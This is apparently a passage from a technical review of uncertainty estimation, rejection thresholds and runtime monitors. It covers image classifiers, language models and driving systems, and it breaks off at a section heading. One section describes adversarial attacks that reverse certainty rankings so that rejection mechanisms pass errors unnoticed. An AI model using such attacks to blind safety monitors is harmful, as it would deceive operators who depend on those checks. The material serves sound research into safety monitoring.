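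VOLTA was compared with ten other methods, each trained three times. The next table shows some of the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images.

| Method | Passes | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 1 | 87.7% | 1.0 | 0.802 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 87.0% | 2.7 | 0.777 |
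| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 86.5% | 4.5 | 0.856 |
| Hyperbolic classifier | 1 | 87.1% | 9.2 | 0.861 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 | 87.2% | 1.9 | 0.842 |
| SWAG | 10 | 88.4% | 9.4 | 0.798 |

The Mahalanobis method measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction. The hyperbolic classifier compares features with prototypes in a curved space. SWAG draws sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. The two methods with the highest AUROC are both based on distance and need only a single pass, although the hyperbolic classifier's certainty values are badly calibrated.

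VOLTA had the lowest calibration error but detected unfamiliar images less well than Monte Carlo dropout. Ray and Srivastava defend this as a good balance and write that dropout had a calibration error above 4 points, but their table lists 1.9. In their separate test of VOLTA's components, the full version had a calibration error of 2.4 points, and a version without one of the temperature adjustments had 0.7. The difference in calibration error between VOLTA and dropout is therefore no larger than the differences between VOLTA's versions.

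On CIFAR-100, VOLTA had an AURC of 12.9%, compared with 15.7% for the best other method discussed in the paper. It was also more accurate (66.5% against 62.7%). If both methods ranked their predictions perfectly, their AURCs would be 6.4% and 8.0%, so VOLTA would keep more than half of its advantage just by making fewer errors.

VOLTA's greater accuracy may have little to do with its design. Its features come from a network pretrained on 1.28 million photographs, whereas the other methods used a small network trained from scratch on the CIFAR images. A fair test would give every method the same pretrained features. The comparison also lacks a deep ensemble.

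The component test made one direct comparison between sampling and a single pass. Averaging ten dropout passes gave an AUROC of 0.833, while one pass gave 0.831, and accuracy and calibration were also nearly the same. However, dropout affected only the small encoder, so the passes could not differ much. In the 2020 benchmark, the passes for dropout with VGG16 also agreed too closely to be useful.

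Ray and Srivastava also review earlier research on why a method can be good at one task and poor at another. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis distance succeeds because it uses information that is not useful for classification. Xia and Bouganis found that many methods that are better than softmax at detecting unfamiliar inputs are worse at telling errors from correct predictions on familiar ones. A system that must do both may therefore need a separate score and threshold for each.

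### Why no method is sufficient for unfamiliar inputs

An AUROC of 0.82 offers limited protection. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of the familiar images would reject only 36% of the unfamiliar ones. With the single network's AUROC of 0.78, it would reject 29%. With the credal wrapper's AUROC of 0.952 on far images from CIFAR-10, it would still accept about a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

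The methods that Schwaiger and colleagues compared in 2020 could also detect some of the unfamiliar images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but none was sufficient on its own. Newer results are better in some cases, but they don't change this conclusion.

In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà explained mathematically why a classifier with ReLU activations can become more certain as an input moves away from the training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. An input that keeps moving away in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each class score changes at a constant rate. With two classes, if one class's lead grows by 0.2 for every unit of distance, starting from zero, its softmax certainty is 0.88 after 10 units and 0.99995 after 50.

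Averaging several networks can change the value that certainty approaches far from the training data, but certainty still levels off, so moving even further away no longer raises the uncertainty. In an ensemble of five, each network gives almost all its probability to one class at that distance. If all five predict the same class, the ensemble's certainty approaches 1. If one disagrees, it approaches 0.8. Entropy, variance and mutual information level off too, because they depend on the same probabilities. Ulmer and Cinà therefore conclude that these techniques can't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs.

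The proof assumes that the network is piecewise linear, that its output function levels off as softmax does, and that an input feature can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the proof doesn't show that a particular image classifier will fail. It is more relevant to sensor readings or laboratory values, where a faulty device might report a number thousands of times too large. Checking that each input lies within its expected range would catch this error. The proof doesn't apply to DUQ as long as the features keep moving away from the class centres, because DUQ's values then fall towards zero.

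### Attacks on certainty values

Attacks on classifiers usually try to change the predicted class, as in Smith and Gal's experiment with cats and dogs. An attacker can also change only the certainty values. The network's accuracy then stays the same, but the system can no longer use them to select which predictions to reject.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that very small changes to ImageNet images could make networks more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones. The attack worked against softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and SelectiveNet, a network trained to reject some of its own inputs. It also worked when the attacker had no knowledge of the network. Measuring disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members therefore did not reliably protect against the attack.

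Evidential methods were also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tested several networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, including evidential deep learning and Posterior Network. Under attack, their uncertainty scores no longer reliably separated errors from correct predictions or unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Training on altered images helped only a little. Median smoothing, which takes the median result over many noisy copies of the input, helped considerably more. But it requires many passes, so an evidential network that uses it is no longer faster than a sampling-based method.

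A reversed ranking is worse than having no certainty values. Suppose a network makes 900 correct and 100 false predictions, and an attack gives the false ones the highest certainty values. A system that rejects the 200 least certain predictions would reject only correct ones. Of the 800 it accepts, 12.5% would be false, compared with 10% without rejection. A more cautious method, a higher threshold or temperature scaling wouldn't help, because the system would still reject the false predictions last. Monitoring overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, since the predicted classes haven't changed. To notice it, an operator would have to check the accepted predictions separately against true labels.

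## Repeated answers and single-pass confidence in language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers even though the weights stay the same. A system can get a certainty value by comparing several answers or by examining just one. Even a short answer usually takes several passes, one per token, so "single-pass" here means that a method needs only one answer.

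### Agreement and semantic entropy

The simplest sampling-based method draws several answers and uses the share of the most common one as the certainty value. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) calls this self-consistency. The method suits multiple-choice and numerical questions, where matching answers are easy to count. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers even though they mean the same thing.

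Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping the answers by meaning:

1. Draw ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model judges this by comparing each new answer with the first answer in every existing group.
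3. Calculate the entropy over the groups, with each group's share of the answers as its probability.

The result is the semantic entropy. This version needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses token probabilities, but the two performed similarly.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It writes "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "It's Sydney" once and "Melbourne" once. The most common wording makes up only 0.3 of the answers. Grouping the answers by meaning gives six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne, so agreement is 0.6 and semantic entropy is 0.90.

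*HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a certainty value, which the last column shows for several possible sets of ten answers.

| Answers per group | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Certainty from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
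| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |

With ten answers, agreement can only change in steps of 0.1, so many questions tie, and a threshold of 0.91 has the same effect as one of 0.99. The value is also imprecise. If a model gives a particular answer 80% of the time, all ten answers will match in about 11% of trials.

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" every time, it gets an agreement of 1.0 and a semantic entropy of 0. It would get the same scores for answering "Canberra" every time, so no threshold can separate the wrong answer from the right one. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change with the random draw, which they call confabulations. They state that it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, for example because it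 learned a common misconception.

Repeated answers have this limitation because they all come from the same weights, unlike the passes of Monte Carlo dropout or the members of a deep ensemble. They only show how one network divides its probability among different meanings.

The grouping can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and one gave only the year, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. The software package by Hofman and colleagues offers an alternative, spectral entropy, which avoids hard boundaries between groups by measuring how similar the answers' numerical representations are.

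### Certainty from one answer

The cheapest certainty value comes from the token probabilities, which the model calculates anyway. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this shrinks as answers get longer. The usual correction is the geometric mean. For an answer of m tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_m:

certainty = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m)^(1/m)

In the Australian example, suppose the model's probabilities match the shares of the ten answers and "It's" is a single token. "It's" then has a probability of 0.3, and "Canberra" has a probability of 0.67 after it. The answer "It's Canberra" therefore has a probability of 0.2, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.45. Its meaning has a probability of 0.6, because other wordings of the same answer account for the remaining 0.4. Low token probability can therefore reflect a choice of wording that has no bearing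 on whether the answer is right.

A second option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) question the reliability of such numbers because language models learn from human writing, and most people judge their own certainty badly on unfamiliar topics. A model that imitated this writing perfectly would be just as badly calibrated.

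The third option is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the outputs of its internal units) as input. A correctness probe is trained on questions with known answers to predict whether the model's answer will be right. It resembles learned confidence, except that the language model's weights stay fixed.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train the probe to predict semantic entropy instead. For each training question, they record the activations, draw ten answers and label the question as having high or low semantic entropy. Training needs no correct answers because the labels come from the model's own answers. The system needs the ten answers only during training. It can even use the activations at the end of the question to reject it before the model generates an answer.

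To check that the probe measured uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added to each question a passage containing its answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too. But the probe may have learned a shortcut on one dataset, which contained many yes-or-no questions. Such questions tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that recognising them was enough for a high score.

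### How the sampling temperature moves the value

Before it draws each token, the system usually applies the same formula as temperature scaling to the raw scores. At a low temperature T, the answers vary less. The table shows the effect on the Australian example, assuming single-token answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "Canberra" | Entropy | Chance that all ten answers agree |
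|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.06% |

With an agreement threshold of 0.95, a system would almost always accept this answer at T = 0.1 and almost never at T = 1, although the network and the question are the same. Kapoor and colleagues point out that at a temperature of zero a model always gives its answer a probability of 1, which is useless as a measure of confidence. The temperature therefore helps determine how cautious the method looks, as the penalty weight λ does in learned confidence.

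*HACK* (2025) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of false answers Mistral models gave with high certainty. Some of these errors also occurred at a temperature of 1, so raising the temperature doesn't remove the problem.

Semantic entropy also depends on the number of answers sampled. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 175 coding problems and grouped programs that behaved the same way. Semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with 5 programs per problem to 2.23 with 30. Part of this rise is automatic, since 30 programs can form more groups than 5. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of programs, as *HalluScan* does, would instead give a fall of about 14%. A threshold chosen for one number of answers therefore doesn't carry over to another, with or without this division.

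The sampling temperature can also change how well the values rank the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, found the best ranking on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images and found the best results between 0.8 and 1.0, with little improvement from sampling more than about 15 answers. Farquhar and colleagues, who used a temperature of 1, did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. The best temperature probably depends on the model and the task, so it needs testing along with the threshold.

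### The results from 2024

Most early comparisons favoured sampling for ranking. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.687 for a correctness probe across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The probe did even worse on questions unlike those it had been trained on.

Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes handled new kinds of questions better than correctness probes but did not match the sampling-based methods. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the share of ten answers with the same meaning was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly, while stated confidence ranked them fairly well but was badly calibrated. Fine-tuning the language model to predict its own errors worked better than both and needed only about 1,000 graded answers.

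### Probes and semantic entropy on the same questions

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* compared both families on four models with 3 to 8 billion weights each, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral series. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical examinations).

The table shows averages over the four models. The last two columns give the target calibration error in percentage points, for target risks between 5% and 30%. The bottom row averages the paper's results for a score that combines the two probes.

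| Method | Extra answers | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, BioASQ | AUROC, MedicalQA | Target error, TriviaQA | Target error, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 18.9 | 27.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 | 8.3 | 18.9 |
| Correctness probe | 0 | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
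| Both probes | 0 | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 | 6.3 | 17.9 |

On TriviaQA, the two probes together ranked answers as well as semantic entropy did and came closer to the target risks, without drawing any extra answers. On the biomedical and medical questions, semantic entropy did better on both measures, so the extra computation was more worthwhile there. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers and grouping them by meaning. Grouping takes between 9 comparisons, if all the answers have the same meaning, and 45, if all differ, and each comparison is made in both directions.

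These results probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because they were trained on 700 questions from the same dataset as the test questions. In practice, the questions may be of a new kind, and semantic entropy did better on those in the 2024 results. Each test set also had only 150 questions, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

The result depends on the model, which averages do not show. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher than the correctness probe with Llama (0.884 against 0.813) and lower with Qwen (0.844 against 0.888). Many of Qwen's answers, both correct and false, had a semantic entropy of zero. The correctness probe gave these answers different values and rated many of the false ones as riskier, so it could separate some of the errors that repeated sampling had missed.

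The paper therefore recommends combining semantic entropy with the correctness probe and reports that this generally improves on entropy alone, but its detailed results are less favourable. The combination had a higher AUROC than entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 pairs of model and dataset, and a lower E-AURC in 7. It helped with Qwen on all three datasets but made the ranking worse with Llama on all three. The combination suits a model that often repeats its mistakes. A developer can check for this by counting the false answers among those with zero entropy.

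Only about half of the Mistral model's answers to BioASQ questions were correct. Methods based on entropy alone could not reduce selective risk to 15% without rejecting nearly all answers. Adding the correctness probe made this possible at a useful coverage.

On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, even semantic entropy had a target calibration error of 41 points. Part of this error arises because the paper assigns the model's full error rate to a system that rejects every question, although such a system would never act on a false answer. The high error means the methods were not useful on these questions, but it overstates the danger.

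### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before its answer, so each extra answer takes a lot of computation. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They used three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per answer.

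They also tested a combined value, which is the average of agreement and the mean stated confidence of the answers in the majority. If two answers match and have stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the combined value is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Method | Answers | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
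| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Outside mathematics, agreement among eight answers scored only two to three percentage points higher than a single stated confidence and took about eight times the computation. Its larger lead in mathematics comes mostly from 60 competition problems, where agreement scored 0.900 and a single stated confidence scored 0.664. On the largest mathematics task, which has 1,351 questions, a single stated confidence scored slightly higher (0.787 against 0.776).

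Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence within the tested range. This is true of the averages when both use the same number of answers, but at eight answers agreement scored higher on 4 of the 17 tasks, including law (0.668, against 0.594 for stated confidence).

Combining the agreement between two answers with stated confidence was the best use of extra computation, and it beat either method alone with eight answers. With two answers, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so most questions tie. Stated confidence can break these ties, which may explain why the combination helps so much. Going from two answers to eight added another two to four AUROC points but took four times the computation. The study reports only AUROC, not rejection rates or selective risk.

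None of these combinations adds a second network, so an error that one model makes consistently and confidently can still go undetected. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds the disagreement between language models to the variation within each one. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this lowered the AURC to 0.278, from 0.325 for the better of the two components. At 80% coverage, though, accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.2%. Other models can reveal a repeated mistake only if they don't share it, and deep ensembles have the same limit.

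## Choosing a method and a threshold for a safety-critical system

Rejecting a prediction makes a system safer only if the fallback does less harm than the error would. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that some fallbacks are less urgent than others. A doctor might have an hour to review a scan, but a car has only seconds to stop.

A fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) notes that redundancy lowers failure rates only if the redundant parts fail independently. For example, a second camera is a poor fallback when fog has made the first camera's network uncertain.

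### What the monitor has to detect

Aravantinos and Schlicht explain where certainty values could fit into ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers begin with the hazards of the whole vehicle and derive requirements for its parts from them, so a neural network can be judged safe or unsafe only as part of a vehicle. If careful design can't make a failure rare enough, engineers add a mechanism that detects the fault while the vehicle is running and reacts to it. A threshold on certainty values is one such mechanism.

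To judge the rejection mechanism, engineers need a list of specific faults. "Wrong class" is too broad, because mistaking a pedestrian for a car and mistaking a car for a pedestrian have different consequences. For each fault, engineers measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of occurrences that the mechanism detects. This differs from a classifier's coverage, which is the share of predictions it accepts. If a system rejects 90 of 100 false predictions, its overall diagnostic coverage is 90%, but its diagnostic coverage for pedestrians mistaken for cars could be only 50%.

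A fault either occurs or doesn't, so Aravantinos and Schlicht treat the certainty value only as a means of detecting it. They consider counting the faults a threshold detects more promising than checking whether each certainty value is realistic. On this view, a badly calibrated method is acceptable if its threshold works on test data.

A certainty threshold can't catch every fault. An object detector gives a certainty value only to the objects it reports, so if it overlooks a pedestrian, the system has no prediction to reject. Tests on image classification don't reveal this problem, because a classifier outputs a class for every image.

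### Chow's rule

If a designer can put a cost on each mistake, Chow's rule, published in 1970, gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an accepted error costs E, a rejection costs R and an accepted correct prediction costs nothing. For a prediction that is correct with probability p:

expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × E

cost of rejecting = R

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is less than R, which means:

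p > 1 − R/E

If an error costs 1,000 and a rejection costs 10, the system should reject any prediction whose probability p of being correct is below 0.99. At p = 0.98, for example, accepting costs 20 on average, while rejecting costs 10. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the system only needs to determine which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value.

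The costs can change with the situation, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection depend on the input. If an emergency stop costs 10 on an empty street and 200 on a busy motorway, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.80 when the car joins the motorway.

Some errors can also be more harmful than others. Suppose a network gives "static object" a probability of 0.995 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.005. If mistaking a pedestrian for a static object is assigned a harm of 10,000, accepting the prediction has an average harm of 50, so the system should reject it even though its certainty value is above 0.99. When errors differ in harm, the system needs the probabilities of all the classes, not just the largest one.

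Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. An invented example shows how harmful a wrong scale can be. A network's predictions are correct for 99.8% of 9,000 easy images and 90% of 1,000 difficult ones. Three methods give the easy images a higher certainty value than the difficult ones, but on different scales. The system applies the threshold of 0.99 to each method's values.

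| Certainty values (easy, difficult) | Accepted errors | Rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 0.998, 0.90 | 18 | 1,000 | 28,000 |
| Overconfident: 0.999, 0.995 | 118 | 0 | 118,000 |
| Cautious: 0.90, 0.40 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With the cautious values, the system rejects everything. A threshold of 0.5 would reduce its cost to 28,000, but Chow's rule can't produce that threshold because it assumes that a confidence of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being correct. Real cautious methods can have the same problem. For example, an evidential network with ten classes needs 890 units of evidence for one class before that class reaches an expected probability of 0.99.

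Good average calibration isn't enough either. In the ImageNet test by Wieczorek and colleagues, the lowest calibration error of any method compared was 1.18 percentage points, which is more than the 1% error rate allowed at the threshold. The error may be smaller among the most certain predictions, but checking this takes many examples. If the true hit rate is 98%, a set of 100 predictions has a 40% chance of containing at most one error, which would give an observed hit rate of 99% or better.

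### Setting the threshold from held-out data

A designer can avoid interpreting the certainty values by measuring how often accepted predictions are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The designer supplies a trained classifier, any certainty score, labelled examples, a target selective risk and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The procedure returns a suitable threshold and an upper bound on the risk. Only the order of the scores matters, so a cautious method has no disadvantage.

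The bound comes from the binomial distribution. If the true selective risk is r, the probability of seeing no errors among n accepted predictions is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, a designer therefore needs about 3,000 accepted predictions without a single error. At 60% coverage, that means labelling 5,000 images. Each error in the sample raises the number required:

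| Errors found | Accepted predictions needed to show a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The choice of formula makes a large difference at such low risks. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the measured risk is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Keeping that chance to 5% with ε = 0.001 requires about 1.8 million accepted predictions. The inequality covers every possible error rate, so the bound doesn't tighten when errors are rare, even though results then vary much less. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the exact binomial calculation, but its ImageNet demonstration sets a target risk of 15%, which is 150 times the 0.1% in the table.

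The simple formula applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. If a designer tries many thresholds on the same data, one of them may pass by luck. A binary search over 8,000 examples tries about 13 thresholds. Dividing the 5% chance of failure equally among them raises the required number of error-free predictions from 3,000 to about 5,600. The designer can avoid this increase by choosing the threshold on one dataset and testing it once on another.

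*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a search that starts at the highest threshold and works down. According to the paper, the search returns the largest threshold that meets the target, but the smallest would be more useful because it accepts more predictions.

Selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold can remove correct predictions and leave the errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by measuring how strongly the chosen threshold depends on individual calibration examples. It uses that measure to bound the error probability averaged over possible calibration sets, without assuming anything about the shape of the data distribution. The binomial method instead gives a threshold that meets the target for at least 95% of such sets.

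These bounds all apply to the average risk over accepted predictions, which can hide a high risk in one group. If pedestrians at night make up 1% of the accepted predictions and the network is wrong about 5% of them, they add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk. To show that the risk for this group is below 0.1%, a designer needs 3,000 accepted night-time pedestrians.

### Why distribution shift breaks the bound

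The binomial formula assumes that the calibration examples and the later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Video frames are not independent, even when the distribution stays the same. At 25 frames per second, a two-minute drive produces 3,000 images, but many of them show almost the same scene, so they are much weaker evidence than images of 3,000 separate scenes.

A distribution shift changes the risk. Suppose the selective risk is 0.1% in clear weather and 5% in fog, and all the calibration images show clear weather. If a tenth of the accepted predictions later come from fog, the risk rises to 0.59%, almost six times the certified level. Calibrating on more clear-weather images would tighten the bound but wouldn't detect this increase.

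Weiss and Tonella instead set the threshold by the rate of false alarms, which are correct predictions that the system rejects. They argue that the errors in a validation set can't represent all the conditions that will cause errors later. They chose thresholds that should reject about 10% of correct predictions, then applied them to clean and artificially corrupted images. The table shows their results for softmax certainty.

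| Dataset | Selective risk, clean | Selective risk, corrupted | Coverage, clean | Coverage, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | below 0.5% | 4% | 88% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 11% | 83% | 82% |
| Traffic signs | 4% | 3% | 74% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 16% | 25% | 79% | 54% |

The corruption hardly affected the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and the thresholds still worked there. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97% on clean images to 76% on corrupted ones, selective risk rose at least eightfold, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions rejected, rose from 10% to about 38%. The threshold still helped, since accepting every prediction would have meant a risk of 24%.

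### Studies of runtime monitors

Weiss and Tonella compared softmax certainty, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Flipout, a Bayesian neural network with random weights. They combined the sampling-based methods with several uncertainty scores and ranked the results by the S₁-score, the harmonic mean of coverage and accuracy on accepted predictions. Ensembles using the variation ratio, the share of networks that disagree with the ensemble's prediction, had the best average rank (2.8 out of 15). Softmax certainty ranked about sixth, slightly ahead of most versions of dropout, and Flipout ranked last. About 20 networks or forward passes were enough for most uncertainty scores.

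The ensemble's lead depends heavily on the score. When the score was the largest averaged probability, the same ensembles had an average rank of 6.3, no better than softmax at 6.2. The S₁-score also weights coverage and accuracy equally, which poorly suits most safety-critical systems. Two results for the same ensemble on clean traffic signs show the effect of this weighting. The last column applies the costs of 1,000 per error and 10 per rejection.

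| Score | Coverage | Selective risk | S₁-score | Cost per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 77% | 3% | 0.86 | about 25,000 |
| Largest averaged probability | 68% | 1% | 0.81 | about 10,000 |

The variation ratio has the higher S₁-score but requires more than twice the computation. Weiss and Tonella also define a version of the score whose weights a designer could set to suit the application. They recommend deep ensembles when there is enough computing power, and softmax or dropout otherwise.

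In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether monitors could warn that a simulated car would leave the road. A neural network steered the car using camera images. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted steering angle and used drives in sunny weather to set the alarm threshold. The test data contained 265 failures, caused by bad weather or by faults deliberately introduced into the network.

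The next table gives averages for warnings up to three seconds before a failure. Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure, and recall is the share of failures with an alarm. SelfOracle is an earlier monitor that checks how well an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
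| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 128 passes | 36% | 88% | 46.9 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |

Dropout detected almost as many failures as the ensembles but gave far more false alarms, and extra passes didn't help. Increasing the ensemble from 5 to 50 networks removed most of the false alarms without changing recall. Both ensembles detected every failure one second ahead and 84% of them three seconds ahead, or about 40 metres at the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour.

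These results are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the alarm setting that worked best for it on the test data, which a designer couldn't know in advance. They also calculated uncertainty on recorded drives using newly trained networks, so when a faulty network was steering, the monitor appears to have measured the uncertainty of other networks. Warnings came before failures, but the researchers did not test whether a fallback could have prevented the failures.

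### Running time and memory

In the driving study, running time was roughly proportional to the number of passes. The ensembles and dropout both took about 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds per pass on a desktop processor, so the five-network ensemble was fast mainly because it needed only five. Memory was not a problem in this study, where each network took up only 4.7 MB. The 50-network ensemble used 1.37 GB and dropout used 0.64 GB. With large networks, storing 50 sets of weights could be a serious problem.

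More recently, netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025) measured the speed of four object detectors on a data-centre graphics card and on an ordinary processor. All four used YOLO11n, a small detector for devices with limited computing power.

| Method | Frames per second, graphics card | Frames per second, processor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | about 750 | 21 |
| Evidential deep learning | slightly fewer | 19 |
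| Ensemble | below 600 | 16 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 200 | below 7 |

On the processor, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move 0.7 metres between frames with plain confidence and about 2 metres with dropout. Evidential deep learning added little time, as expected of a single-pass method. The ensemble was also fairly fast because it duplicated only parts of the network.

The detectors were trained mostly on clear-weather street scenes and tested on other scenes, many with fog or rain. They found objects about equally well, but plain confidence was best at distinguishing correct detections from false ones, with evidential deep learning close behind. This is good evidence that a slower method isn't necessarily better. It is weaker evidence against deep ensembles, because the predictions of networks that share most of their weights have less room to differ.

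In surgical robotics, *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for a single pass. The sensor measures the force at the tip of an instrument through eight optical channels, some of which can fail when a fibre breaks. The network predicts the force in three directions and a variance for each. Training on data with channels deliberately removed taught it to predict a high variance when information was missing.

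| Method | Rank correlation with error, all channels | Rank correlation with error, four channels missing | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.56 | 0.63 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 0.57 | 0.63 | 30 |

The relative amounts of computation match the number of passes, and Sun and colleagues report no running times, so parallel processing could make the real differences in delay smaller. The result also depends on knowing the likely fault in advance, so that developers can simulate it during training. This is possible for a missing channel, but not for every unfamiliar object a car might meet.

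Some single-pass methods, such as variance propagation, can be slow. A designer should therefore measure the delay on the intended hardware, including the slowest cases, because the average delay doesn't show whether the fallback will always start in time.

### Two thresholds and three states

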